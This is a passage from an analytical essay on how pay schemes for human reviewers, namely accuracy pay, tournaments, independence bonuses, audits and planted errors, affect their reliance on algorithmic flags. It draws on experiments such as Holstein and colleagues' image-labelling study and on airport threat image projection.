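The order of the steps may explain it better. In Vienna, participants could put extra effort into a first estimate and still adopt the algorithm's estimate afterwards. Applying the honours formula took almost no effort, so the obvious way to try harder was to second-guess it. Reviewers with a queue of flagged items are in a similar position to the people using that formula, because they see the flag from the start. If this explanation is right, accuracy pay would be less likely to cause needless overrides where reviewers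 record their own judgement before seeing the flag. Neither experiment tested this, and they differed in many other ways, including the task, the amounts of money and when they took place.

### Do people follow the source they believe is better?

Accuracy pay may make people act on their existing beliefs about whether they or the algorithm is more accurate, which could reconcile the two results. When money is at stake, those who trust the algorithm more than themselves would follow it more, and those who trust themselves more would override it more. Whether this improves their decisions would depend on whether their beliefs are right.

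Greiner and colleagues' questionnaire results are consistent with this. Accuracy pay raised participants' reported use of the algorithm by about 8 points but did not significantly change how credible they found it, so they seem to have acted more on the trust they already had. The hypothesis can also explain why mentioning human experts had an effect only under fixed pay. Mentioning them did not significantly raise credibility either, so it may have made people more comfortable with the advice without changing how accurate they thought it was. People paid for accuracy would have had less reason to act on that comfort.

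Johnson's study of invented diseases and the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues also fit this pattern. Higher stakes were associated with more over-reliance in Johnson's study, where participants had little reason to trust their own diagnoses, and with less in the maze experiment, where they could trust their own check of the route.

Almost any result would fit this hypothesis. If reliance rises with pay, one can say that people trusted the algorithm, and if it falls, that they trusted themselves. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask participants how accurate they think they and the algorithm are, then randomly assign the pay. They would also need to include some algorithms that are more accurate than the participants and some that are less accurate. None of the experiments above did all of this. If the hypothesis is right, participants' stated beliefs should predict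 whether pay raises or lowers their reliance, even when those beliefs are wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain how pay affects reliance. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), another study in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that people preferred help from a person when their pay was framed as a reward for doing well, but were more open to help from an AI when it was framed as a loss for doing badly. The pattern held for different amounts of money. Neither the accept-or-check model nor the belief hypothesis predicts this, because the framing changes neither the accuracy of the help nor the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer.

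If the hypothesis is broadly right, an employer that pays for accuracy also needs to check whether its reviewers' beliefs about the algorithm are correct. Reviewers may not be able to correct mistaken beliefs through experience alone. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022) reports an experiment in which 1,263 people did an estimation task with algorithmic advice and could not tell how good the algorithm was, even after using it.

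People may find it easier to learn about themselves. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, managers could choose between their own decisions and an algorithm's. When the researchers told managers how well they had done at hiring, the share who delegated to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

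## Tournaments among reviewers who see the same flag

Competing for a tournament prize makes people work harder, which may help reviewers find the algorithm's mistakes. But it may also lead them to override a flag that is probably correct, because they get ahead only by being right when their rivals are wrong, and a flag that everybody sees and follows can't put anyone ahead.

### How much harder people work for a prize

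Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, measured how competition affects effort. They hired 236 students to test a simple program on tablets, in rooms of four. The students tapped red squares as they appeared, with a ten-second wait between screens. Each student could collect $25 after ten minutes' work and a questionnaire, but the researchers asked them to continue for up to 40 minutes. In some rooms, students received only this fixed pay. In others, the student with the most points won an extra $30 or $15. In the rest, everyone earned a piece rate of 3⅓ cents a point.

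Students with fixed pay worked for about 16 minutes on average, and those competing for $30 worked nearly 14 minutes longer. Their total effort, measured by how often they tapped the button to move on, was 88% higher. The prize raised the wage bill by 30%, so each unit of effort cost over a third less. The $15 prize and the piece rate did about as well as the $30 prize, with no significant differences among the three, so an employer who only wants more effort may not need a competition.

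Nearly all of the extra effort came from students staying longer. Students competing for $30 worked only about 4% harder per minute than those with fixed pay. Reviewers on a set shift can't stay longer, so a prize might increase their effort much less. The experiment also shows little about how pay affects care, because the task was so easy that students missed only 45 of 30,585 red squares, and these misses were unrelated to pay.

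Men worked longer than women for the $30 prize, but not under the other schemes. *Effects of Workplace Competition on Work Time and Gender Inequality* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2024) adds a second experiment, in which men were more likely than women to choose tournament pay over a wage when the prize was larger. The 2019 paper cites research in which large skill gaps lowered competitors' average effort, though skill made almost no difference in the red-squares task. Where skill does matter, a reviewer who always finishes in the middle of the ranking may stop trying.

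### Ten reviewers and one prize

Reviewers who see the same flag can't all get ahead by following it, whereas the students could all get ahead by tapping more squares.

Suppose ten reviewers compete for one prize, and a single item decides the ranking, with ties settled by a random draw. The item's flag has an 80% chance of being right, and no reviewer can tell whether it is. If the other nine uphold the flag, a reviewer who also upholds it has a 10% chance of the prize, because all ten are right or wrong together. A reviewer who overrides it wins outright if the flag is wrong, which gives a 20% chance. Overriding therefore doubles the reviewer's chance of winning, even though the override is probably wrong. Under accuracy pay, the same override would cut the reviewer's expected reward by three quarters.

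Not everyone will override, because those who do share the prize when the flag is wrong. If two override and eight uphold, each of the ten has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody gains by switching. On average, 68% of their decisions are then right, compared with 80% if all ten had upheld the flag. Reviewer B in the first section, who overrode every fifth flag without looking, was also right 68% of the time.

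The loss of accuracy can be smaller when the ranking covers more items. If there are 100 items and the nine rivals uphold every flag, a single override is enough to break the tie. The reviewer would override the flag they doubt most. If that flag has a 40% chance of being wrong, overriding it gives the reviewer a 40% chance of the prize and reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. The loss could grow if rivals do the same, since a reviewer may then need more overrides to get ahead.

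### How the number of prizes changes reliance

When everybody else follows the flag, following it gives a reviewer the same chance of a prize as anyone else. Overriding it gives a chance equal to the flag's error rate. So an override pays if:

flag's error rate > number of prizes ÷ number of reviewers

With five prizes for ten reviewers, upholding the flag gives a 50% chance and overriding it gives 20%.

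An employer with $50 to award could therefore discourage blind overrides by splitting the money into more prizes, but this also reduces the reward for checking. Suppose one reviewer can check the item and always find the truth. They win outright if the flag is wrong and tie with the other nine if it is right. These are the reviewer's average winnings when the nine rivals uphold the flag:

| Prizes | Uphold | Override without checking | Check |
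|---|---|---|---|
| One of $50 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| Two of $25 | $5 | $5 | $9 |
| Five of $10 | $5 | $2 | $6 |
| Nine of $5.56 | $5 | $1.11 | $5.11 |

With one prize, a check earns $4 more than a blind override, so a reviewer who wouldn't check for an extra $4 will override blindly. With two prizes, a blind override earns no more than accepting the flag unchecked, and a check still earns $4 more than either. With five prizes, the advantage of checking falls to $1, and with nine it almost disappears. Two prizes work well here because the share of winners equals the flag's error rate. An employer may not know that rate, and it varies from flag to flag.

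A scheme that penalizes only the lowest-ranked of ten reviewers works like one that gives equal prizes to the top nine. Someone who upholds the flag has a 90% chance of avoiding last place, and someone who overrides it has a 20% chance. Reviewers trying to avoid last place therefore have a reason to follow the flag, while those competing for first place have a reason to override it. Miller and colleagues describe "forced ranking", in which managers must place set shares of staff in the top and bottom groups. Under such a scheme, a reviewer hoping to reach the top group might override the same flag that a reviewer worried about the bottom group might uphold.

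### Forecasting contests

Economists have analysed the same incentive among forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model a contest in which a very large number of people predict a figure, such as economic growth, and the closest wins. All of them share some public information, and each also has a private estimate. An honest forecast averages the two according to their precision. If the private estimate has precision τ and the public information has precision ν, the private estimate gets this weight:

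honest weight = τ ÷ (τ + ν)

Honest forecasts cluster around the public figure, so a forecaster who is right there shares the prize with many others. Moving a little further away hardly reduces the chance of being right, but it reduces the number of people to share with. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy, the weight on the private estimate rises to:

contest weight = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) ÷ 2ν

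Ottaviani and Sørensen find the opposite incentive among forecasters who want to seem talented. An observer who assumes a forecast is honest can work out the private estimate behind it, and will think better of the forecaster if that estimate was close to the truth. Since the truth probably lies nearer to the public figure than the private estimate does, the forecaster pretends that their estimate was nearer to it too. The weight that the forecast gives the private estimate falls to the square of the weight it would have in an honest forecast.

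For reviewers, the algorithm's estimate would take the place of the public information. If the algorithm's estimate is 100 and the reviewer's own is 120, the formulas give these final estimates:

| Aim | Both equally precise | Algorithm four times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 110 | 104 |
| Winning a contest | 112.4 | 107.8 |
| Seeming talented | 105 | 100.8 |

With the more precise algorithm, the contest reduces the weight of advice from 0.80 to 0.61, and the wish to seem talented raises it to 0.96. The second effect depends on observers not expecting forecasters to shade their forecasts. If observers do expect it, forecasts in the model become vaguer but not biased. Forecasters who already know they are good also have a reason to exaggerate. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines contests and reputation in one model. Many reviewers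 would face both, since they may compete for a bonus while a supervisor forms an opinion of them.

The even odds in the ten-reviewer example also have a parallel in this research. Forecasters with no private information spread out until their forecasts match the public probabilities, just as eight of the ten reviewers upheld a flag that was right 80% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that real forecasters exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the contest model predicts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a contestant who modelled both the likely result of each game and what competitors would submit, then chose an entry based on both. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts, so predicting competitors' entries did not help them.

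Competition can also discourage people from sharing what they know. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), a top-ten forecaster admits to commenting less on the forecasting site Metaculus, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A reviewer in a tournament who notices that the algorithm misreads sarcasm would have the same reason not to tell the other reviewers.

An employer who knew how much contestants exaggerated could in principle correct their estimates and recover their private information. This correction doesn't work for a single yes-or-no decision, because the employer can't tell a gamble from an honest disagreement.

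### Why a tournament raised reliance in Vienna

Greiner and colleagues found that people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on the algorithm in a tournament than under fixed pay. This doesn't necessarily contradict the contest model, because a tournament gives people a reason to be accurate as well as a reason to stand out, while fixed pay gives them neither. Accuracy pay gives them only a reason to be accurate, so comparing it with the tournament is a better test of whether people tried to stand out. That comparison is inconclusive, because whether accuracy pay raised reliance more than the tournament did depends on how the researchers treated extreme weights of advice.

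The algorithm was also good enough that even a strategic competitor should have relied on it heavily. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, an ideal weight on the advice of about 0.94 corresponds to a weight of about 0.78 in a contest. Participants with fixed pay reported using the algorithm much less than that, so many of them could probably have improved both their accuracy and their chance of winning by following it more closely.

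People estimating prices can also stand out while mostly following the advice. Suppose nine rivals all adopt the algorithm's estimate of $100. A competitor who answers $101 wins whenever the true price is above $100.50, which may be nearly half the time. If that competitor's first estimate was $120, their weight of advice is still 0.95. A reviewer with a yes-or-no flag can stand out only by overriding it, so a tournament could reduce reliance on flags even if it raises reliance on estimates.

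The incentive to override a flag also depends on the number of rivals. With two reviewers and one prize, half of the competitors win, so overriding the flag improves a reviewer's chance of winning only if the flag is more likely to be wrong than right. A tournament with small groups or many prizes would therefore give reviewers little reason to override a flag that is usually right.

Participants' beliefs about their rivals may matter more. Suppose the nine rivals ignore the flag and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A reviewer who follows the flag then has an 11.4% chance of the prize, compared with 10% for using their own judgement, if it is as good as their rivals', and 2.9% for overriding the flag blindly. Participants who thought their rivals had no advice, or would distrust it, could reasonably have expected to improve their chances by following it. Even in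 the original example, overriding is no longer the better choice once a reviewer expects two of the nine others to do it.

Working this out takes several steps of reasoning about other people, and participants who estimated ten prices may not have tried. The tournament and accuracy pay raised their reported use of the algorithm about equally, as one would expect if they treated both as rewards for accuracy. Reviewers who compete every month would have more time to learn how their rivals behave.

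*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether participants in a strategic game received no advice, private advice or advice that they all shared. The researchers predicted that people would converge on private advice faster than on shared advice. However, they studied how players reach an equilibrium, which differs from judging items that have a right answer.

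In practice, reviewers on a team may not see the same flags. Suppose ten reviewers each judge a different item, and the flags are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A reviewer then has a 10% chance of the prize by following the flag and a 2.5% chance by overriding it. Dividing the queue removes the reason to gamble, although the ranking then depends partly on who gets the easier items. Some of the incentive to gamble returns if the algorithm makes the same mistake on a whole category of posts, because reviewers who follow it will then be wrong together even on different items.

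## Bonuses for independent judgement

A tournament can reward reviewers for overriding a flag they haven't checked. An employer who wants them to check flags can pay for that directly, with a bonus for each item they solve correctly without accepting the flag. In theory, a small bonus is enough. When Holstein and colleagues tried this, people accepted far fewer of the AI's answers, but many seem to have earned the bonus by copying the AI.

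### How large the bonus should be

To offset the effort of checking in the accept-or-check model, Holstein and colleagues add a bonus B, which a reviewer earns only by checking an item and getting it right. The average payoff from accepting stays the same, and the payoff from checking becomes:

checking: H × (R + L + B) − L − C

The reviewer now follows this rule:

accept if A ≥ H + (H × B − C) ÷ (R + L)

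The bias towards acceptance disappears when H × B equals C, which gives the size of the bonus:

B = C ÷ H

For a reviewer who is right 85% of the time and values the effort of a check at 1p, the bonus needed to offset that effort is 1p ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2p. It has to exceed 1p because the reviewer earns it on only 85% of the items they check. With this bonus and accuracy pay of 6p, checking earns 5.1p on average after effort. The reviewer therefore checks a flag that is right 70% of the time, since accepting it would earn only 4.2p on average, but accepts one that is right 90% of the time, which earns 5.4p.

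This is much cheaper than raising the stake. Accuracy pay of 60p still left the bar slightly too low, at 83%.

The bonus is easy to set too high, though. Above about 2.2p, this reviewer would do better to check every item, including those with flags that are certain to be right. Misestimating the effort of a check also puts the bar in the wrong place. With a 1.2p bonus, the bar is 93% if a check really costs the reviewer 0.5p, and 52% if it costs 3p.

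The bonus also needs to be combined with accuracy pay. Salaried reviewers with nothing else at stake earn the same whether they accept a good flag or a bad one. A bonus below 1.2p would leave them accepting every flag, and a larger one would make them check every flag.

### Three schemes with the same maximum pay

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's label, its confidence in one of four bands, and any bonus on offer. They could accept the label or solve the image themselves. If they chose to solve it, they saw a grid of the 16 categories and could no longer see the AI's label.

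The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. Their selection method implies that the AI was right on all ten images where it did better and wrong on all ten where people did better.

Each participant received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more under one of three schemes, with 60 people in each:

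- *Accuracy pay* gave 6p per correct answer.
- The *uniform bonus* gave 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
- The *targeted bonus* gave 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving an image on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Half of the images qualified.

The researchers set the uniform bonus by assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds, rather than by calculating C ÷ H. At that speed, someone who solved every image would finish 15 and get half of them right, while someone who accepted every label would finish all 30 and also get half right. With a 3p bonus, both strategies pay 45p. They pay equally only across the whole set, so the bonus doesn't give participants the right incentive on each image.

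These are the averages that Holstein and colleagues report:

| | Accuracy pay | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| – where the AI was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| – where people were better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| – where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| – where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
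| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

On images where people did better than the algorithm, the targeted group accepted fewer wrong labels and got 7.4 percentage points more answers right. On images where people and the algorithm did about equally well, both bonus groups scored about 60%, slightly below the accuracy-pay group's 61.3%.

### A problem with the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly raised overall accuracy, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. A *t* beyond about 2 in either direction is the usual standard for significance. Their own appendix gives the size of the effect as *d* = 0.087, meaning that the gap between the two groups is less than a tenth of the typical spread between people. For two groups of *n* people, the two figures should be related like this:

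t ≈ d × √(n ÷ 2)

With 60 people in each group, *t* should be about 0.5. If the bonus had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur more than 60% of the time.

The same check gives these results for the other main findings:

| Finding, compared with accuracy pay | *d* | Reported *t* | *t* with 60 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uniform bonus | −0.10 | −6.01 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.04 | 0.5 |
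| Accuracy where people were better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.69 | 1.4 |
| Labels accepted, uniform bonus | −1.59 | −133.48 | −8.7 |
| Labels accepted, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.06 | −7.3 |
| Labels accepted where people were better, targeted bonus | −0.45 | −20.32 | −2.4 |

The large fall in acceptance easily survives, and the fall in acceptance of wrong labels under the targeted bonus narrowly survives, but none of the changes in accuracy do. The targeted bonus may well have helped on the images where people were better, but 60 people per group is too few to establish this.

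The researchers would have needed about 6,700 people in each group to get a *t* of 5.04 from an effect this small. The way they weighted participants may explain the discrepancy. They weighted each person by the precision of their result, calculated as the number of images completed divided by p × (1 − p), where *p* is the person's rate of correct answers or accepted labels. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, so the test may have treated the weights as numbers of people.

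The weights also distort the averages. Before the researchers' cap on extreme weights, someone who accepted one label in 25 gets more than six times the weight of someone who accepted half, so the overall acceptance rates are skewed towards people who rarely accepted labels. Each set had ten images, so a simple average of the three sets' rates should be close to the overall rate. That average is 33% for the targeted bonus, well above the reported 19.9%. It is 21% for the uniform bonus and 48% for accuracy pay.

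Simple average accuracy was 64.2% under accuracy pay, 64.1% under the uniform bonus and 68.1% under the targeted bonus. On these figures, the uniform bonus made almost no difference to accuracy, and the targeted bonus raised it by about four points. The reported effect size implies enough variation between people that even a four-point gain would fall just short of statistical significance. A better test would analyse the individual decisions, allowing for differences between people and images.

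Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing people's effort rather than increasing it overall. Their evidence is that the targeted group significantly outperformed the accuracy-pay group only on images that carried a bonus. But the gains differed little, at 1.3 points on those images and 1.0 on the others.

Acceptance rates are better evidence for their argument. People in the targeted group accepted 10% of labels when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't. Some of that gap would have appeared without any bonus, because participants could see that the AI was less confident about the images that carried one.

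### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

Participants could claim the bonus without working independently by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's label, which they had just seen. Holstein and colleagues found that people chose to solve an image and gave the AI's answer 17% of the time under accuracy pay, 32% under the targeted bonus and 45% under the uniform bonus. With 60 people per group, the rise from 17% to 45% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

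These rates include people who honestly reached the same answer as the AI. Nobody had a reason to copy under accuracy pay, so the 17% is presumably honest agreement. People who solve more images will also agree with the AI more often. One participant wrote that they solved images to get the bonus even when the AI was right. This explains why they chose that button but doesn't show that they copied.

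Stronger evidence comes from the ten images on which the AI was better. Accepting the label on these was always correct, so the table implies how often participants were right when they chose to solve:

- Under accuracy pay, people solved 26.6% of these images and got about 30% of those right.
- Under the uniform bonus, they solved 70.3% and got about 77% right.
- Under the targeted bonus, they solved 47.7% and got about 73% right.

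The calculation is rough because the researchers weighted acceptance and accuracy differently. Even so, a 3p bonus is unlikely to have more than doubled people's ability to recognise images that most earlier annotators had struggled with. Some of the rise could come from easier images, since people on accuracy pay probably solved only the images where they doubted the AI. The label may also have influenced people who were trying to judge independently, since someone who has just read "bear" may find it easier to see a bear in a blurred picture.

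The evidence on speed supports the same conclusion. The uniform-bonus group solved roughly four fifths of about 27 images, or at least 21, in five minutes. They would have solved 15 at the 20 seconds per image that the researchers had assumed.

Copying also changes the meaning of one of Holstein and colleagues' main warnings, that both bonuses caused under-reliance. They concluded this because people accepted fewer labels on the images where the AI was better. But the AI's label was the correct answer on those images, so the share of final answers that were correct is also the share that followed the AI. That share was 81% under accuracy pay, 84% under the uniform bonus and 87% under the targeted bonus. Participants with a bonus pressed the accept button less, but their final answers followed the AI at least as often as under accuracy pay.

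### What copying does to the theory

If reviewers can copy, accepting a flag openly is never their best choice. Copying earns A × (R + B) on average, less any penalties, and takes almost no effort. The reviewer then compares copying with a genuine check, and checks only when the flag's accuracy is below this bar:

H − C ÷ (R + L + B)

This is the original rule for accuracy pay, with the bonus added to the reward. The uniform bonus raises the reward from 3p to 6p, so the reviewer who is right 85% of the time has a bar of 68%, the same as under accuracy pay of 6p. The calculated bonus of 1.2p raises the bar only to 71%, because it now works as a small pay rise for correct answers.

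The targeted bonus works better because it is available only where the AI is probably wrong. If a low-confidence label is right 37.5% of the time, copying it earns an average of 3.4p out of a possible 9p, while checking it earns the same reviewer 6.7p after subtracting the cost of effort. This may be why, when reviewers chose to solve, the targeted group gave the AI's answer less often than the uniform-bonus group.

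Once a bonus for independent judgement becomes ordinary accuracy pay, it has the same weaknesses. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that accuracy pay did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

The more accurate the algorithm, the larger the bonus needed to make checking it worthwhile. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who can submit the AI's output with no effort, or make an effort and catch some of its mistakes. A check is useful only when the AI is wrong. If a check costs the worker 1p and catches 85% of errors, the employer has to pay about 12p per correct answer to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about £1.18 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

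Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the correctness of answers, the payment grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. More elaborate rules, such as a prize for reaching a target, may slow this growth but can't cap it. The result also covers pay for agreeing with other workers. They propose paying a bonus on planted errors instead.

Copying would be even harder to detect in an ordinary review queue. With 16 categories, two independent guesses will rarely be wrong in the same way, so someone who repeats the AI's mistakes stands out. But when reviewers can only uphold or override a flag, anyone who misjudges a case the AI got wrong will make the same mistake as the AI, whether or not they copied it. If the employer adds a button marked "I checked this", reviewers will have a reason to press it every time.

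The employer could instead hide the AI's answer until the reviewer asks for it, and pay the bonus only on items the reviewer decides without asking. This is harder when reviewers see only flagged items, because they already know what the algorithm decided. A separate bonus for independence may not always be necessary. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ordinary pay for correct answers made participants ask for the AI's advice less often, and it also led those with access to the advice to give more correct answers.

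### More mental work and fewer finished items

Participants with the targeted bonus found the task more demanding, scoring 0.40 points above the accuracy-pay group's average of 4.18 on a standard mental workload questionnaire (p = 0.027). The uniform-bonus group scored almost the same as the accuracy-pay group, as one would expect if many of its members were copying.

The targeted group also completed the fewest images, at 23.6 on average. The difference from the uniform-bonus group (26.9) is statistically significant, but the difference from the accuracy-pay group (25.4) could be chance (p = 0.091). Holstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the difference from the accuracy-pay group to the extra mental load, but that estimate is too uncertain to be of much use to an employer.

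Accuracy per completed image is therefore an incomplete measure of the schemes. Multiplying it by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person under accuracy pay, 17.0 under the uniform bonus and 15.4 under the targeted bonus. An employer with a long queue might prefer the scheme with the lowest accuracy. An employer most concerned with avoiding a few serious mistakes might accept slower work, but would have to hire more people to clear the same queue.

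The maximum pay was the same under all three schemes, so the targeted group got no extra money for the harder work. Holstein and colleagues write that employers who use such a bonus should compensate workers for the added load and give them a say in the design.

### Paying people to correct a biased algorithm

A bonus can also target a particular kind of mistake. In *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan ran two experiments with real-world data in which they paid people to find and correct biased predictions. They intended the money to provide the motivation required by the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people examine a message closely only if they are motivated and able to do so.

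In the first experiment, people paid to correct bias made less biased decisions than a control group, and their predictions were about as accurate. The second experiment compared this incentive with one for accuracy. The advantage of paying for bias correction depended on *need for cognition*, a person's inclination towards effortful thinking. People who scored high on it responded more strongly and reduced bias more.

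The second comparison is more useful to an employer. Any payment might make people more careful, so the first experiment's comparison with a control group can't show that paying specifically for bias correction matters. The second comparison suggests that it can, but that reviewers may not all respond the same way.

Lower bias at the same accuracy doesn't prove that reviewers examined individual predictions more closely. Suppose an insurer's algorithm looks for fraud in two districts, each with 100 honest claims. It wrongly flags 20 of these in the north and 10 in the south, and correctly flags 20 fraudulent claims in the north. A reviewer who overrides every second northern flag without reading it will, on average, clear 10 honest claims and let 10 fraudulent ones through. The two districts then have the same number of wrongly flagged claims, and the total number of errors hasn't changed.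 The reviewer would earn the full bonus if it depended on closing that gap.

Li and Fan's finding about need for cognition is some evidence against this explanation for their results, since blind overriding takes no effortful thought. An employer could discourage blind overriding by paying for each correct override and deducting money for each wrong one. If the two amounts were equal, overriding northern flags at random would earn nothing on average.

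### What the employer has to know in advance

Each kind of bonus depends on different information. To set a uniform bonus, the employer has to know how much effort a check takes and how often the reviewer is right. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. The employer also has to measure reviewers' accuracy with the flag hidden, or copying the flag will make them look more accurate than they are.

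The targeted bonus replaces those estimates with the AI's confidence, which works only if the confidence matches the AI's real accuracy. Holstein and colleagues adjusted the confidence by temperature scaling, a common method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on a separate set of images. They also considered the AI's accuracy in each confidence band when selecting the 30 images. An employer can't select incoming posts or claims this way.

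A person may not do better than the AI even when the AI's confidence is low. On five of the 30 images, neither people nor the AI typically performed well, so effort on those images was probably wasted. The researchers set the bonus cut-off at 50% confidence and did not test others. In a yes-or-no task, a model that picks the more likely answer always has at least 50% confidence, so an employer would need a higher cut-off.

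To pay a bonus for correcting bias, an employer must know which group the algorithm treats wrongly and whether it flags that group too often or too rarely. The employer can learn this from an audit that compares the algorithm's errors across groups, and doesn't need to know how confident the algorithm is.

Suppose a moderation algorithm flags harmless posts in one dialect as abuse, with 95% confidence. A targeted bonus would pay reviewers nothing for checking these posts, and might draw them away to posts where the algorithm is less sure. A bonus for correcting bias would cover these posts once the employer had discovered the problem. If the algorithm's mistakes instead came from blurred photographs and followed no pattern across groups, the bias bonus would miss them, but the targeted bonus might cover them if the algorithm's confidence was low.

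An employer who knows the direction of a bias can sometimes correct the algorithm instead, for example by raising the threshold for flagging posts in that dialect. Paying reviewers makes more sense when they can tell which flags on those posts are wrong, because a higher threshold would also let some real abuse through. The employer would have to repeat the audit whenever the algorithm changed. If an update removed the bias but the bonus stayed, reviewers would still have a reason to look for wrong flags in that dialect and might start overriding correct ones.

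## Audits, planted errors and penalties

Employers can pay reviewers for accuracy only if they know the correct decisions, and in most review queues they don't. If an auditor determined the correct decision for every item, the employer would hardly need the reviewer. Employers therefore judge reviewers on a sample of their decisions, on test items with known answers, or on how well they agree with colleagues. All three methods can fail to reward reviewers for checking the algorithm's flags, and paying for agreement can even penalize them for it.

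### What a random audit finds

Suppose a reviewer upholds 1,000 flags without reading them, and 99% of the flags are correct, so ten decisions are wrong. An auditor who examines a random 5% of the decisions finds half an error on average, and none about 60% of the time.

A careful colleague who catches nine of the ten wrong flags has a clean audit 95% of the time. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is checking anything, and becomes weaker as the algorithm improves. The employer could make up for small audits with a large deduction for each error found, as under a piece rate, but pay would then depend heavily on luck, because a careless reviewer would usually lose nothing and a careful one would occasionally lose a large sum for a single mistake.

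### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors give the auditor more to find. Suppose the employer slips ten wrong flags into the queue and requires each reviewer to catch at least six:

| Share of wrong flags the reviewer catches | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.6% |

A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong flags fails the test only 0.2% of the time, and one who catches 20% passes 0.6% of the time. The test is much less reliable for reviewers in between. More than a third of those who catch half of the wrong flags would pass. With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 24, about 13% would pass.

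Planted errors also make checking cheaper for the employer. Yin and colleagues' model implied a payment of about £1.18 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check catches 85% of errors and the reviewer values the effort of each check at 1p. Over 1,000 items, that comes to roughly £1,175. If ten of the 1,000 items are planted errors and the employer pays only for catching those, the bonus still has to be about £1.18, because checking everything takes £10 worth of effort and catches 8.5 planted errors on average. But the employer pays it 8 or 9 times instead of nearly 1,000 times, for a total of about £10. The bonus doesn't have to rise as the algorithm improves, because the employer decides how many errors to plant.

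To stop reviewers from earning this bonus by overriding every flag, the employer can also include ten items whose flags are known to be correct and deduct £1.18 for each of those flags they override.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their screeners search X-ray images for weapons without algorithmic flags to review, but real weapons are so rare that ordinary audits would reveal very little. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below the minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

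In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied whether the fake threats look real. Screeners at their airport detected 88% of the fakes on average. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images and collected at least 12 ratings for each. After correcting for oversampling images that screeners had missed, they estimated that 34% showed a visible defect or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray and 8% of images of bags.

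If screeners recognise fakes by their defects, the hit rate will overstate how well they find real weapons. Suppose a reviewer recognises a third of the planted errors on sight and catches half of the rest. They score 67%, which would usually pass a six-out-of-ten test, but they catch only half of the real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how real the images looked to people examining them for defects. They did not measure how often screeners recognise a fake during a shift, so the size of this bias is unknown.

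A planted flag could avoid some of these defects. The employer can attach a false flag to a real post that auditors have already cleared, without editing the post. But the flag must look like one the algorithm could have produced. If the algorithm's real mistakes involve sarcasm and the planted ones involve holiday photographs, reviewers can pass the test without learning to catch the real mistakes.

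### Known-answer questions in crowdwork

Online labour platforms call test items *gold questions*. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a paper on extracting rules from databases, describes a typical pay rule. Each set of questions contained one test question, and workers who got it wrong received nothing for the other answers in the set.

Withholding a set's pay for a wrong answer on a test question creates only a modest stake. Suppose a set has ten questions, one of them a test, and the other nine pay 5p each. A wrong answer has a one in ten chance of being on the test question, where it costs the worker 45p. The average cost of a wrong answer is therefore 4.5p, a little less than the pay for one question. As long as workers can't tell which question is the test, the rule amounts to ordinary accuracy pay.

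There is some evidence that payments of this kind work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study by Harris in which positive incentives based on gold questions made workers more accurate.

The mix of answers in the test questions matters as much as the payment. *Swift Linked Data Miner* used questions with both "yes" and "no" answers, so that nobody could pass by always choosing the same one. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, cites El Maarry and colleagues' finding that highly skewed answers are the biggest threat to this kind of test. A queue in which 99% of flags are correct is an extreme case. If the employer draws known-answer items from it at random, a reviewer who upholds every flag will score about 99%.

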